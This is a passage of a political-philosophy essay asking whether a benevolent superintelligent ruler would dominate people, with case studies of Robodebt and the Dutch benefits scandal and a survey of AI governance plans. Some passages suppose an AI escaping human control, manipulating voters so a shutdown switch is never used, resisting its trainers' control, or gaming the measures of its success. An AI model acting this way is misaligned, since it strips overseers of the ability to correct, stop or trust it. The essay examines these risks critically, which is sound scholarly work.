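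Some republicans could accept this conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, has written that he does not want there to be a God. In the Bible, Job complains that there is no umpire between him and God, which is very close to a complaint of domination. But the comparison is weak because the builders of a superintelligence would be choosing a master for everybody else, and nobody is deciding whether to make God. God is also good by definition, while engineers would have to succeed in making an AI good.

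Luck also finds some support in Pettit's own work. After describing his republican institutions in 1997, Pettit wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could keep them going. Luck suggests that Pettit may have seen a superintelligence as a promising candidate to run a free state, but allows that the phrase may be rhetorical. Even if Pettit meant it literally, the remark would not help the case for the authority on the Nile, because his institutions included elections, courts and rights of challenge, which citizens could use to check the machines in office.

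Luck would change the first premise to hold that people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate them for the right reasons. Luck calls this optimal freedom. The right kind of dominator would leave people as much freedom as possible and treat every interference as a drawback. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

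To support the proposal, Luck compares two imagined futures. In both, a superintelligent AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and people decide to protect their luxuries by attacking any alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people.

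It is better, but bringing it about does not require an uncontrolled power. Republicans do not protect a liberty to attack other peoples, so a law against such attacks would take away nothing they value. The attackers must not control whoever stops them, but the potential victims could have that control. A federation in which the aliens had votes might order the same rescue. Luck's example is stronger where the victims could never share control, as with animals and future generations. Even there, it supports only a guardian with power over certain decisions, whereas the authority on the Nile has power over all of them.

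Luck's other comparison is with parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing all of it would cost children the care and intimacy they need. She wants the arrangement that dominates children least while still giving them those things. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children. The comparison supports little more than that modest claim, because parents lose their power when children grow up, and in the meantime a court can remove a child from a cruel home. Swan rejects the parental model for adults in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, part of a debate about why God should have authority over people. The objection also applies to an AI.

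Another difficulty with optimal freedom is that someone has to decide when interference is right. In Luck's account the dominator decides, so people get as much freedom as it thinks they should have, as the slaves of a conscientious master do. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply that the idea of being rightly dominated is highly problematic even if people grasp how the AI works, and more so if they do not. Luck, however, is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

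### Asking a perfect ruler for permission

Some participants in online debates about superintelligence go further than Luck and doubt that a perfect ruler would need rules at all. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that democracy could survive only if whoever controlled a superintelligence allowed it. One commenter on the essay described the rule of law as mostly a response to incomplete trust in governments. Fixed rules sometimes give results that everybody regrets, the commenter argued, so it would be better to let a benevolent, superintelligent ruler do what was best in each case. On this view, some rights would also become unnecessary. Many Americans put up with hate speech because they do not trust officials to decide which speech to ban, but a perfect ruler could decide correctly.

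A 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, made a similar case. People can process only so much information, tend to favour their friends, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, and general rules help them cope with these limits. Advanced AI does not share them, so rules may matter less once it can serve the same purposes.

The commenter also addressed the worry that people could not plan their lives without knowing what was allowed, answering that they could ask the AI, which would reply at once. This would make life predictable, but republicans object to people having to ask before they act. Someone who has to ask is dealing with Pettit's doorkeeper, even if the doorkeeper is prompt and nearly always says yes. A published rule gives people something to rely on without asking, and something to cite if the ruler departs from it.

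Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, accept part of the case against old institutions. They expect new technology to make individual predictions so accurate that counting votes will add little to what governments know. But they think democracy's ability to correct errors will matter more, because the future will be harder to foresee and bad policies could last much longer, for instance under dictators with very long lives. Voters can correct errors without knowing which policy is best, as long as they notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. This is a good reason to keep elections wherever rulers make mistakes, but it doesn't apply to the authority on the Nile, which makes none.

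Goldstein and Salib also argue that people have different values and that democratic institutions let them compromise. This argument applies even to a ruler that never makes a factual mistake. Suppose that one way of sharing the Nile would give Ethiopia more factories and another would let more Egyptian families go on farming. Even if the AI could predict the consequences of each exactly, it would still have to choose between them. Saying that it always serves people's interests hides this choice, because people disagree about what their interests are. In a passage of *On the People's Terms* that Luck quotes, Pettit treats imposing one's own reading of other people's interests on them as a model case of domination. The authority does this whenever people's values conflict with its own ranking of them.

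### Four versions of the authority

Whether the AI dominates people, and who else might, depends on how it works and who controls it. The example has not yet specified either.

| | Is there domination? | By whom? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI could harm people but will not | Yes | The AI |
| The AI cannot form the will to harm people | Yes, if it has discretion | The AI; before it starts work, its makers |
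| Operators can redirect the AI | Yes | The operators, and the AI too if it could refuse them |
| An elected body can stop the AI | No, if the body really can and people share control of it | Otherwise the AI, the body, or both |

All of this assumes that an AI can dominate anyone. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will and so cannot be dominating agents. On their view, government by algorithm could even reduce domination, since it would remove officials' discretion and moods. But they require that citizens have equal influence over whoever runs the algorithm, because otherwise it may just transmit its creators' will. Hamilton applies the point to social media, where companies can use algorithms to shape what people see and do without having to answer for it.

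The argument is plausible for a program that scores loan applications, but much less plausible for the authority on the Nile. Pettit does not require an agent to be conscious or human, since he counts companies and states as agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List give a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright as an example of a simple agent. An AI that plans water releases months ahead and defends the dam against two governments would easily qualify as an agent.

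If a benevolent AI could harm people but will not, it dominates them as a kind master does, but with far more power. Carter and Kramer, who care about the probability of interference, would see little or no loss of freedom, because that probability is zero in this example.

An AI that cannot form the will to harm anyone is harder to classify. Republicans distrust a virtuous ruler partly because virtue can lapse, and this AI's cannot. But it would still have a great deal to decide. In a dry year it could favour Egyptian rice or Ethiopian factories without wishing anybody ill, and the losers could do nothing about it. To remove this discretion, its makers would have to give it a formula that settled every case, such as fixed shares of the river's monthly flow. The AI would then be less a ruler than a tool for applying its makers' law.

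While writing that law, the makers would hold uncontrolled power over everyone who would live under it. *By Strong Default* raises the same problem about an AI trained to protect democracy, since a small group would still control the training. The essay suggests that laws might be able to require the training to be public, but it warns that nobody could later correct a mistake in an AI built to resist changes.

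Once even the makers could not alter the formula, they too would lose their power over people, and there might be no dominator left on Pettit's account. Gädeke's systemic domination does not fit well either, because it depends on people who keep the rules going, and this system would need none. If the formula followed people's interests as they judged them, the system's power might not even be arbitrary under Pettit's 1997 wording. The system would still fail his later wording, which requires that people control the power themselves. They would be stuck with a government they could not control, although nobody would be their master. That seems a real loss, but it is closer to living with a harsh climate than to slavery, and republicans have not said much about it.

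If operators can redirect the AI, the dominator is easier to identify. The operators dominate everyone the AI rules, even if they never give it an order, and the AI is their instrument, as an army is a general's. If the AI could also refuse their orders, both it and the operators would dominate people. Kolodny's complaint would also apply again, because he thinks that only human beings can rank above one another, and the operators are human.

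The operators might well belong to a single state. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy. They add that if the AI escaped human control, it might take the top place in that hierarchy. If the leading country were the United States, more than 95 per cent of the people under the hierarchy would be foreigners. Americans might keep some control over the operators through elections, but everyone else would be under foreign domination on a larger scale than any empire has achieved.

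*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* defends something like a benevolent AI-backed authority. It argues that past rulers did harm mostly because they were frightened of rivals, greedy for scarce resources or badly informed by flatterers. One person with an obedient superintelligence, it argues, would have no rivals, more wealth than anyone could use and an honest adviser, and would probably become kinder over the centuries. The essay puts the chance of good to very good results at 90 to 99 per cent and of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent, but admits that these figures are very uncertain. No ruler has ever held such secure power, so there is no direct evidence that it would improve anyone. Even if the optimistic part is right, billions of people would still live well only because one person wished it, and the essay gives a republican no reason to call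 them free.

Whether an AI-backed authority dominates people depends more on whether an elected body can stop the AI than on how good the AI's character is. If one can, the authority is an agent with an assigned task, like one of Pettit's commissions, and it does not dominate people as long as they control the elected body equally. If only rich countries voted for that body, it would dominate everyone else through the AI.

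The power to stop the AI must also be usable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a formal override is of little use without the practical capacity to exercise it. A shutdown might do too much harm to be a practical option. If the only control were a switch that shut down the AI everywhere, and cities relied on it for water and food, using the switch over one unfair decision about the Nile would be like leaving the euro over one unfair loan. The body would need to be able to reverse a single decision or replace one part of the system. The AI might also be able to persuade voters never to use the switch. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so an AI with that ability would hold power over the body that was supposed to control it.

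Several AIs might instead restrain each other, as some commenters on *By Strong Default* suggest. This could make abuse less likely, but it would not give people control, just as rival nobles often restrained each other without making their peasants freer.

It may also be difficult to make an AI both very virtuous and easy to stop. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports a trade-off between encouraging AI systems to behave like genuinely virtuous agents and discouraging beliefs and dispositions that would make very powerful systems more autonomous and better able to control people. The paper does not predict that virtuous AIs would make people worse off. They might let humans flourish, perhaps within areas they thought suitable for human abilities. The trade-off is some evidence for Sparrow's argument that an AI's freedom is in deep tension with people's own. Training an AI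 to be an ideal ruler might make it less willing to accept its trainers' control.

### When domination might be worth its price

Sparrow concludes that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, but his premises show at most that they have a strong reason not to want it. He partly recognises this, because he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He insists only that they should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

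Suppose somebody releases an engineered virus that will kill 500 million people. Governments are too slow and too suspicious of each other to contain it, but an AI-backed authority could if it took control of borders, laboratories and hospitals everywhere. A republican can consistently say that the authority would dominate everyone and that people would be right to accept it. The domination would still be a loss, just as losing a leg is a loss for a patient who rightly agrees to an amputation to save her life.

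Luck and Sparrow disagree about whether domination by the right kind of ruler is still bad. Sparrow thinks it remains a loss even when something else outweighs it, while Luck comes close to saying that it is not bad at all. If Luck is right, people under a good enough AI would have no reason to look for an equally effective authority that they could control, whereas on Sparrow's view they should keep looking. Most people would probably prefer the authority they could control, although this may be because they cannot quite believe in a ruler that never goes wrong.

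On Sparrow's view, then, an emergency justifies domination only if nothing less dominating would work. This counts against rushing to build a superintelligent ruler before a rival country does. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make war and a loss of human control more likely, and that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to improve safety, both on its own and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. If such cooperation is possible, the racers would create part of the emergency themselves.

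How long the domination would last also matters. The Roman republic met emergencies by appointing a dictator, who could give orders that citizens normally had a right to challenge, but who had to step down within six months. Machiavelli thought the office did Rome no harm as long as the dictator took power lawfully, held it briefly, and could not change the constitution. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life, and the republic did not recover.

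An authority that an elected body could stop might serve as a dictator of the older kind. The authority on the Nile could not, because nobody could make it leave. It might promise to stand down once the virus was gone, and being benevolent it might keep that promise, but only if it judged that people would be better off without it. If the emergency lasted two years and the authority lasted two hundred, the people who accepted it would have decided mainly for later generations, who could not remove it either.

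## Contesting decisions that people cannot check

A Roman dictator's fellow citizens could usually tell whether the emergency was over. People who gave emergency powers to an AI-backed authority might not be able to, since they would have chosen it for understanding things they did not. A right to challenge its decisions would be of little use to them if they could not tell good decisions from bad ones.

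Tony Rost examines this problem in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost's example is more modest than the all-powerful authority on the Nile and must meet five conditions.

1. An AI system far more capable than any person or human institution, across most of the work of governing, has a defined role alongside human governments.
2. A constitution limits it to a particular task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty.
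3. National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything they have not delegated to it.
4. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
5. Its mandate lapses unless they renew it at regular intervals.

Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. If people could not control even this authority, they would have little hope of controlling a stronger one.

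### Reasons nobody can follow

People may be unable to check a decision because they cannot see how the decision-maker reached it. Rost calls this opacity and gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes and whose maker kept its workings secret. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing, but only with written warnings about the program's limits, and not as the deciding factor. Disclosure would have solved this kind of problem, and better tools for studying AI might solve harder cases.

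Even with full disclosure, people could inspect every step of the system's reasoning and still not follow it, because it would use operations that human minds cannot perform. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult, but a patient reader can understand it. Rost expects the authority's reasoning to be incomprehensible, since its advantage over human governments would come from thinking in ways that people cannot.

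An answer can be hard to find but easy to check, so people may be able to check some decisions they could not have made themselves. Few people could quickly work out which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. If an authority divided a river's water by methods that nobody understood, farmers could still check whether they had received the water it promised them. It would be harder for them to check whether another division would have been fairer, which a farmer with a small share would most want to know.

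Someone who judges authority by how well it serves people, as Raz does, might be content with a good record. Rost thinks this is the most promising defence of such an authority but sees two difficulties with it. The authority might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It could also predict how people would measure its success and aim for good figures. If they counted complaints, it could send a little extra water to the farmers most likely to complain.

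### Checks that fail together

Central banks are also unelected and hard to understand, yet most democracies keep them under some control. Rost explains this by distinguishing three kinds of check. The bank publishes its reasoning, legislators question its officials, and politicians can decline to reappoint a governor who does badly. Each can work when another fails. Legislators who cannot follow the bank's models can still see that inflation is 9 per cent when the target was 2 per cent, and their own economists can help them ask why.

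With a far more capable AI, all three checks would depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work for themselves. Without that ability, they would learn little from published reasoning, could not assess the answers to their questions, and would not know when to replace the system. If three checks each miss one abuse in five and fail independently, all three will miss the same abuse only once in 125 times. But if they all rely on the same experts, who miss one abuse in five, the three together will also miss one in five.

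Rost measures the authority against six requirements and sorts its failures by what it would take to put them right.

| Requirement | Why the authority falls short | What might put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its explanations or its performance | Technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | It would have to accept limits that it could escape | Technical progress |
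| A limited mandate | Its successes lead people to give it more to do | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Too much depends on a single system | Better institutions |
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow the reasons for its decisions | New theory |
| Non-domination | Nobody can effectively contest what it does | New theory |

The sorting is useful because it separates problems that engineers or constitution-writers might solve from those they might not. It is also provisional, since Rost would move the failure of legitimacy to the first group if the system's reasoning turned out to be merely opaque.

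Non-domination probably does not need a new theory to cover decisions that people cannot check. Republicans already hold that a power nobody can contest is dominating, but they lack a remedy here. They would normally rewrite the institution's rules or replace its officials, and neither would help much if the problem were the gap in ability between the institution and the people subject to it.

### Is the result built in?

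Rost applies the six requirements to a ruler whose reasons people cannot follow, although most of these requirements come from theories in which rulers must explain themselves to the people they rule. A critic could say that the authority was therefore bound to fail. Rost answers that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, while emergency powers have often been hard to end. Rost adds that each failure may reveal a fault in the theory instead of the authority, because political theorists have always assumed that rulers and ruled have similar minds.

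The mixed results show that not everything fails the framework's standards. But the critic's charge was that this case is bound to fail them, and studying human institutions cannot test that. Rost's definition of a radical gap in ability makes the charge harder to answer, because a gap counts as radical once overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual checks to work. Those checks therefore fail by definition.

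It is still unclear whether a real system would cross that line, and the answer may differ from task to task. People can check a flood forecast against the flood, but they cannot check in the same way whether a policy prevented a war. Rost similarly suggests at the end of the paper that such an authority should work only where people can judge it by its results.

The claim that human checks mostly fail separately is easier to test, because governments have been automating decisions about their own citizens for years.

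### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government used an automated system, soon known as Robodebt, to look for welfare overpayments. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If a student earned 800 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and reported this correctly, the system would calculate her income as 400 dollars every fortnight. She would appear to have hidden 400 dollars in each fortnight she didn't work, and she would get a bill unless she could explain the difference.

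The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to a judgment approving compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Some people killed themselves after receiving a demand. The method, income averaging, was easy to understand, and anyone who had held a casual job could have seen what was wrong with it. The government's own lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law.

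People could appeal to a tribunal, and many won. Kyrou (2024) counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaging, and about 114 that accepted it, in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech about later reforms. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so people who received a bill could not learn that others had successfully challenged the same kind of bill. After losing a case, the department continued to average other people's income. It did not appeal, because a second hearing would usually have led to a published ruling. One internal recommendation against appealing, from May 2018, included a warning that an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

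Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held in March 2017 that the method was unlawful, but the scheme ran for another 32 months. A woman challenged it in the Federal Court in February 2019. The government cancelled her debt in May, shortly before the hearing, which left the court with nothing to decide. It also cancelled Deanna Amato's debt, but her case continued, according to the University of Sydney (2023), only because the government would not pay interest on the money it had taken. The government conceded the case that November and abandoned the scheme the next morning (Carney 2020).

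Compensation has taken even longer. A class action led to a settlement of A$112 million in 2021. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge who approved it doubted that anyone could have brought the case without a law firm that agreed to be paid only if it won. He also saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A public inquiry then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen, that supported a claim that officials had known or had not cared. In June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million more in compensation. The last payments are due by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. The scheme was the main part of a package that ministers had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions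 as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch courts contributed to the harm that the tax authority did to parents who claimed childcare benefit. For years the authority treated thousands of them as frauds, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded a whole year's benefit back. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and not having Dutch nationality could raise a parent's risk score. Parents sued, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held that the law required them to repay everything.

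In March 2017, the month of Carney's ruling in Australia, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and ought to compensate them, but her superiors did not act. A persistent lawyer, journalists from two news organisations and a few members of parliament eventually exposed what had happened. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Palmen is now the minister responsible for redress.

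By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and awarded them an average of about 40,400 euros each, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). About a third had failed a quick first check and were recognised only after a fuller review, in which officials had more information and heard the parents' own accounts. Parents and others affected had filed nearly 20,000 objections to decisions about redress. Officials upheld, at least in part, 37 per cent of the objections they ruled on.

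*Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that the government hoped to finish paying by the end of 2027 but does not expect to. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to one victim's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the government in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

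These cases weaken the contrast between human institutions and a superintelligent one. Lawyers, tribunals and, in the Netherlands, the highest administrative court all failed to stop methods whose flaws were easy to see. The Australian Government has acknowledged that checks and balances should have ended Robodebt long before a court found it unlawful. But the cases also support Rost's explanation of why checks fail together. In Australia, tribunal members, claimants and even the judge in 2021 depended on a department that controlled what they learned about other cases and its legal advice.

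In both countries, the pressure that finally worked came from people the officials did not control, including judges, reporters, lawyers willing to risk their own money, and legislators who could demand documents. A supranational authority would face fewer such people, and if its decisions were beyond human understanding, the documents might not help.

### A right to an explanation

iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the inquiry into Robodebt said people should be told when a machine makes a decision about them and how they can challenge it. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from any organisation that relied on a high-risk AI system for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on her. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main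 elements of the decision. High-risk uses include deciding who receives public benefits and who must repay them.

Under the Act, this right applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for those systems until 2 December 2027. It is unclear how useful the right will be before then.

Such a law might not have covered Robodebt. The Act does not treat a program as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, and Robodebt's income averaging was arithmetic. The Dutch model learned from data, so it would probably count as AI. But it only selected claims for checking, and officials then decided whether to demand the money back. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether the officials had based that decision on the model's score.

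European data protection law already gives people a similar right over fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a phone contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

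An explanation of this kind is a remedy for opacity. If a system's reasoning were incomprehensible, the organisation using it could still give a clear account of a decision, but the account might leave out most of the reasons for it. A farmer told that she got less water because of a dry spring could not find out that the dry spring was only a small part of the reason.

### Designing an authority that people could challenge

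Australia has since tried to stop departments from losing cases without public notice. Kyrou describes a new tribunal that must publish decisions with important legal or policy consequences, must report patterns of error to ministers, and can make a department attend a hearing. A senior panel can also issue rulings that most other members must take into account. An AI-backed authority would need something similar, because otherwise it could correct its treatment of each person who complained without changing the general policy. But these reforms help only after somebody has recognised an error. Most proposals for controlling a very capable system are meant to help people recognise errors, or to limit the damage when they can't.

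**Separate systems.** Rost's main analysis leaves out authorities made up of several AI systems, but Rost thinks any workable proposal would probably need systems that check one another. If one system divided a river's water and another, built separately, reviewed the division, people could concentrate on the cases where the two disagreed, which would save a great deal of effort. Comparing the systems would not reveal mistakes that both made, and systems that a few companies had trained on much the same data would probably share many. When the systems disagreed, a human panel would have to choose between two arguments it might not understand.

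An authority with a narrow mandate, such as dividing the water of one river, could not also set taxes. But it would still have discretion over the water, like the lifesavers who decide who may swim. Rost describes three ways the mandate could grow. Legislatures may vote to give the authority more work if it does well. In a crisis, it may exceed its powers, succeed, and receive approval afterwards. And since a river affects farming, energy and health, the limits of its task may be unclear. To guard against these dangers, Rost proposes a constitution that is hard to amend, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about the mandate's limits. The first danger is the hardest to prevent, because each extra power would have proper democratic approval.

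An expiry date ends a power unless governments renew it. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, then renewed them repeatedly. A 2015 deadline helped force a real reform, but by then Edward Snowden had leaked documents showing that the government was using one of these powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Expiry gives critics an opportunity to challenge a power, but they still need to know what to criticise. Renewal could also become a formality if an AI system had been running a river for twenty years and no engineer remembered how to do it without the system. The UN Ombudsperson's mandate can lapse while the sanctions continue. With an AI-backed authority, the expiry date should instead apply to the authority's power, and the right of appeal should be permanent.

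**A human power to suspend.** The voting rule for suspension would be hard to get right. If any single government could suspend the authority, it could use that power to extract concessions from the others, as the United States has done with the WTO's Appellate Body. If every government had to agree, the one that gained most from the authority could block the suspension. A majority rule would be better, although it would give little protection to a country that usually lost the vote. For individuals, a simpler rule that put a decision on hold after a serious challenge might achieve more. If Australia had waited to collect each disputed debt until a tribunal had ruled, and had published the rulings, far fewer people would have paid. This rule works less well for water, because leaving one farmer's share unchanged may mean taking water from another.

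**AI assistance for challengers.** The judge in the 2021 Robodebt case spoke of a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between benefit claimants and the state. An AI assistant could reduce that asymmetry. It could have told the student in an hour that her bill depended on averaging, drafted her appeal and, if allowed to read the tribunal's decisions, found that hundreds of people had won on the same point. But against a far more capable authority, a weaker assistant might miss what mattered, and the student could not check the advice of an equally capable one. She would also have to ask who had made the assistant and whether richer people had a better one.

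The assistant would be most useful when it found something that people could verify without following the authority's reasoning, such as a wrong figure, a broken rule, or two similar farms that had received very different treatment. The authority might reply that it had treated the farms differently for a good reason that no human could understand. A constitution could disallow such reasons and require the authority either to justify the difference in terms a human panel can assess or to treat the farms alike. People would sometimes lose a better decision as a result. Republicans should probably accept that loss in ordinary cases, because otherwise the authority could defeat any challenge by saying that the challenger would not understand.

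Together, these safeguards might give people a good deal of editorial control over a limited authority whose results they could observe. Like other rights of appeal, they would not give people a say in the authority's purpose.

### Current plans for governing AI

The main international plans would all have human bodies oversee AI, and none would set up an AI-backed authority. The question is therefore who could challenge those bodies, or use them to challenge the companies and governments that develop the most powerful systems.

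In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, over American objections. They are to summarise the evidence about AI each year without telling governments what to do, and the panel's co-chairs take questions from the Assembly. The dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups, and meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military uses of AI.

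Neither body can interfere with anybody, so neither dominates anybody, and there is no decision to appeal. Someone who disagrees with the panel can publish a reply. The panel could still help people contest power elsewhere by giving a villager or a small country independent evidence to cite when objecting to an AI system. The Robodebt claimants found how useful evidence can be when they finally got the documents. But the panel's evidence will be about AI in general, and the panel cannot make a company or a government hand over its records.

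Britain wants something firmer and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, a group of large economies whose presidency it takes over in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

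Three of these, if governments carried them out, would help people contest decisions. Incident reports and outside checks would produce the kind of information that the Australian department withheld. But the announcement names no one to hear complaints or to decide when to step in. It is only an early statement of aims, and a final text could fill these gaps.

The choice of forum raises Pettit's membership problem again. The G20 includes 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Some members, such as China and Saudi Arabia, do not hold competitive national elections, and most countries have no seat of their own. A host can also try to exclude a member. In November 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, would not invite South Africa to that year's summit.

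Peru is not a member of the compact. Suppose experts working under the compact approved an AI system that hospitals in Lima later used to decide who got treatment first, and the system regularly put patients from the highlands last. If the experts had criticised the system, its developer could have answered them and perhaps taken them to court. The patients would have no obvious way to dispute the approval. Their government could complain, but it would have had no part in writing the standards.

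Britons may also have to wait for enforceable rights. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law, although members of parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. A domestic law could give people in Britain a right to go to court, but a G20 statement of principles would not.

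The compact could follow the World Bank's Inspection Panel by letting any two people affected by an approved system ask the experts to re-examine it, without their government's permission, and by requiring the experts to publish an answer. The patients in Lima would then at least have somewhere to send a complaint. People who have brought complaints to the World Bank would probably advise them to ask for a right to check what happens afterwards as well.
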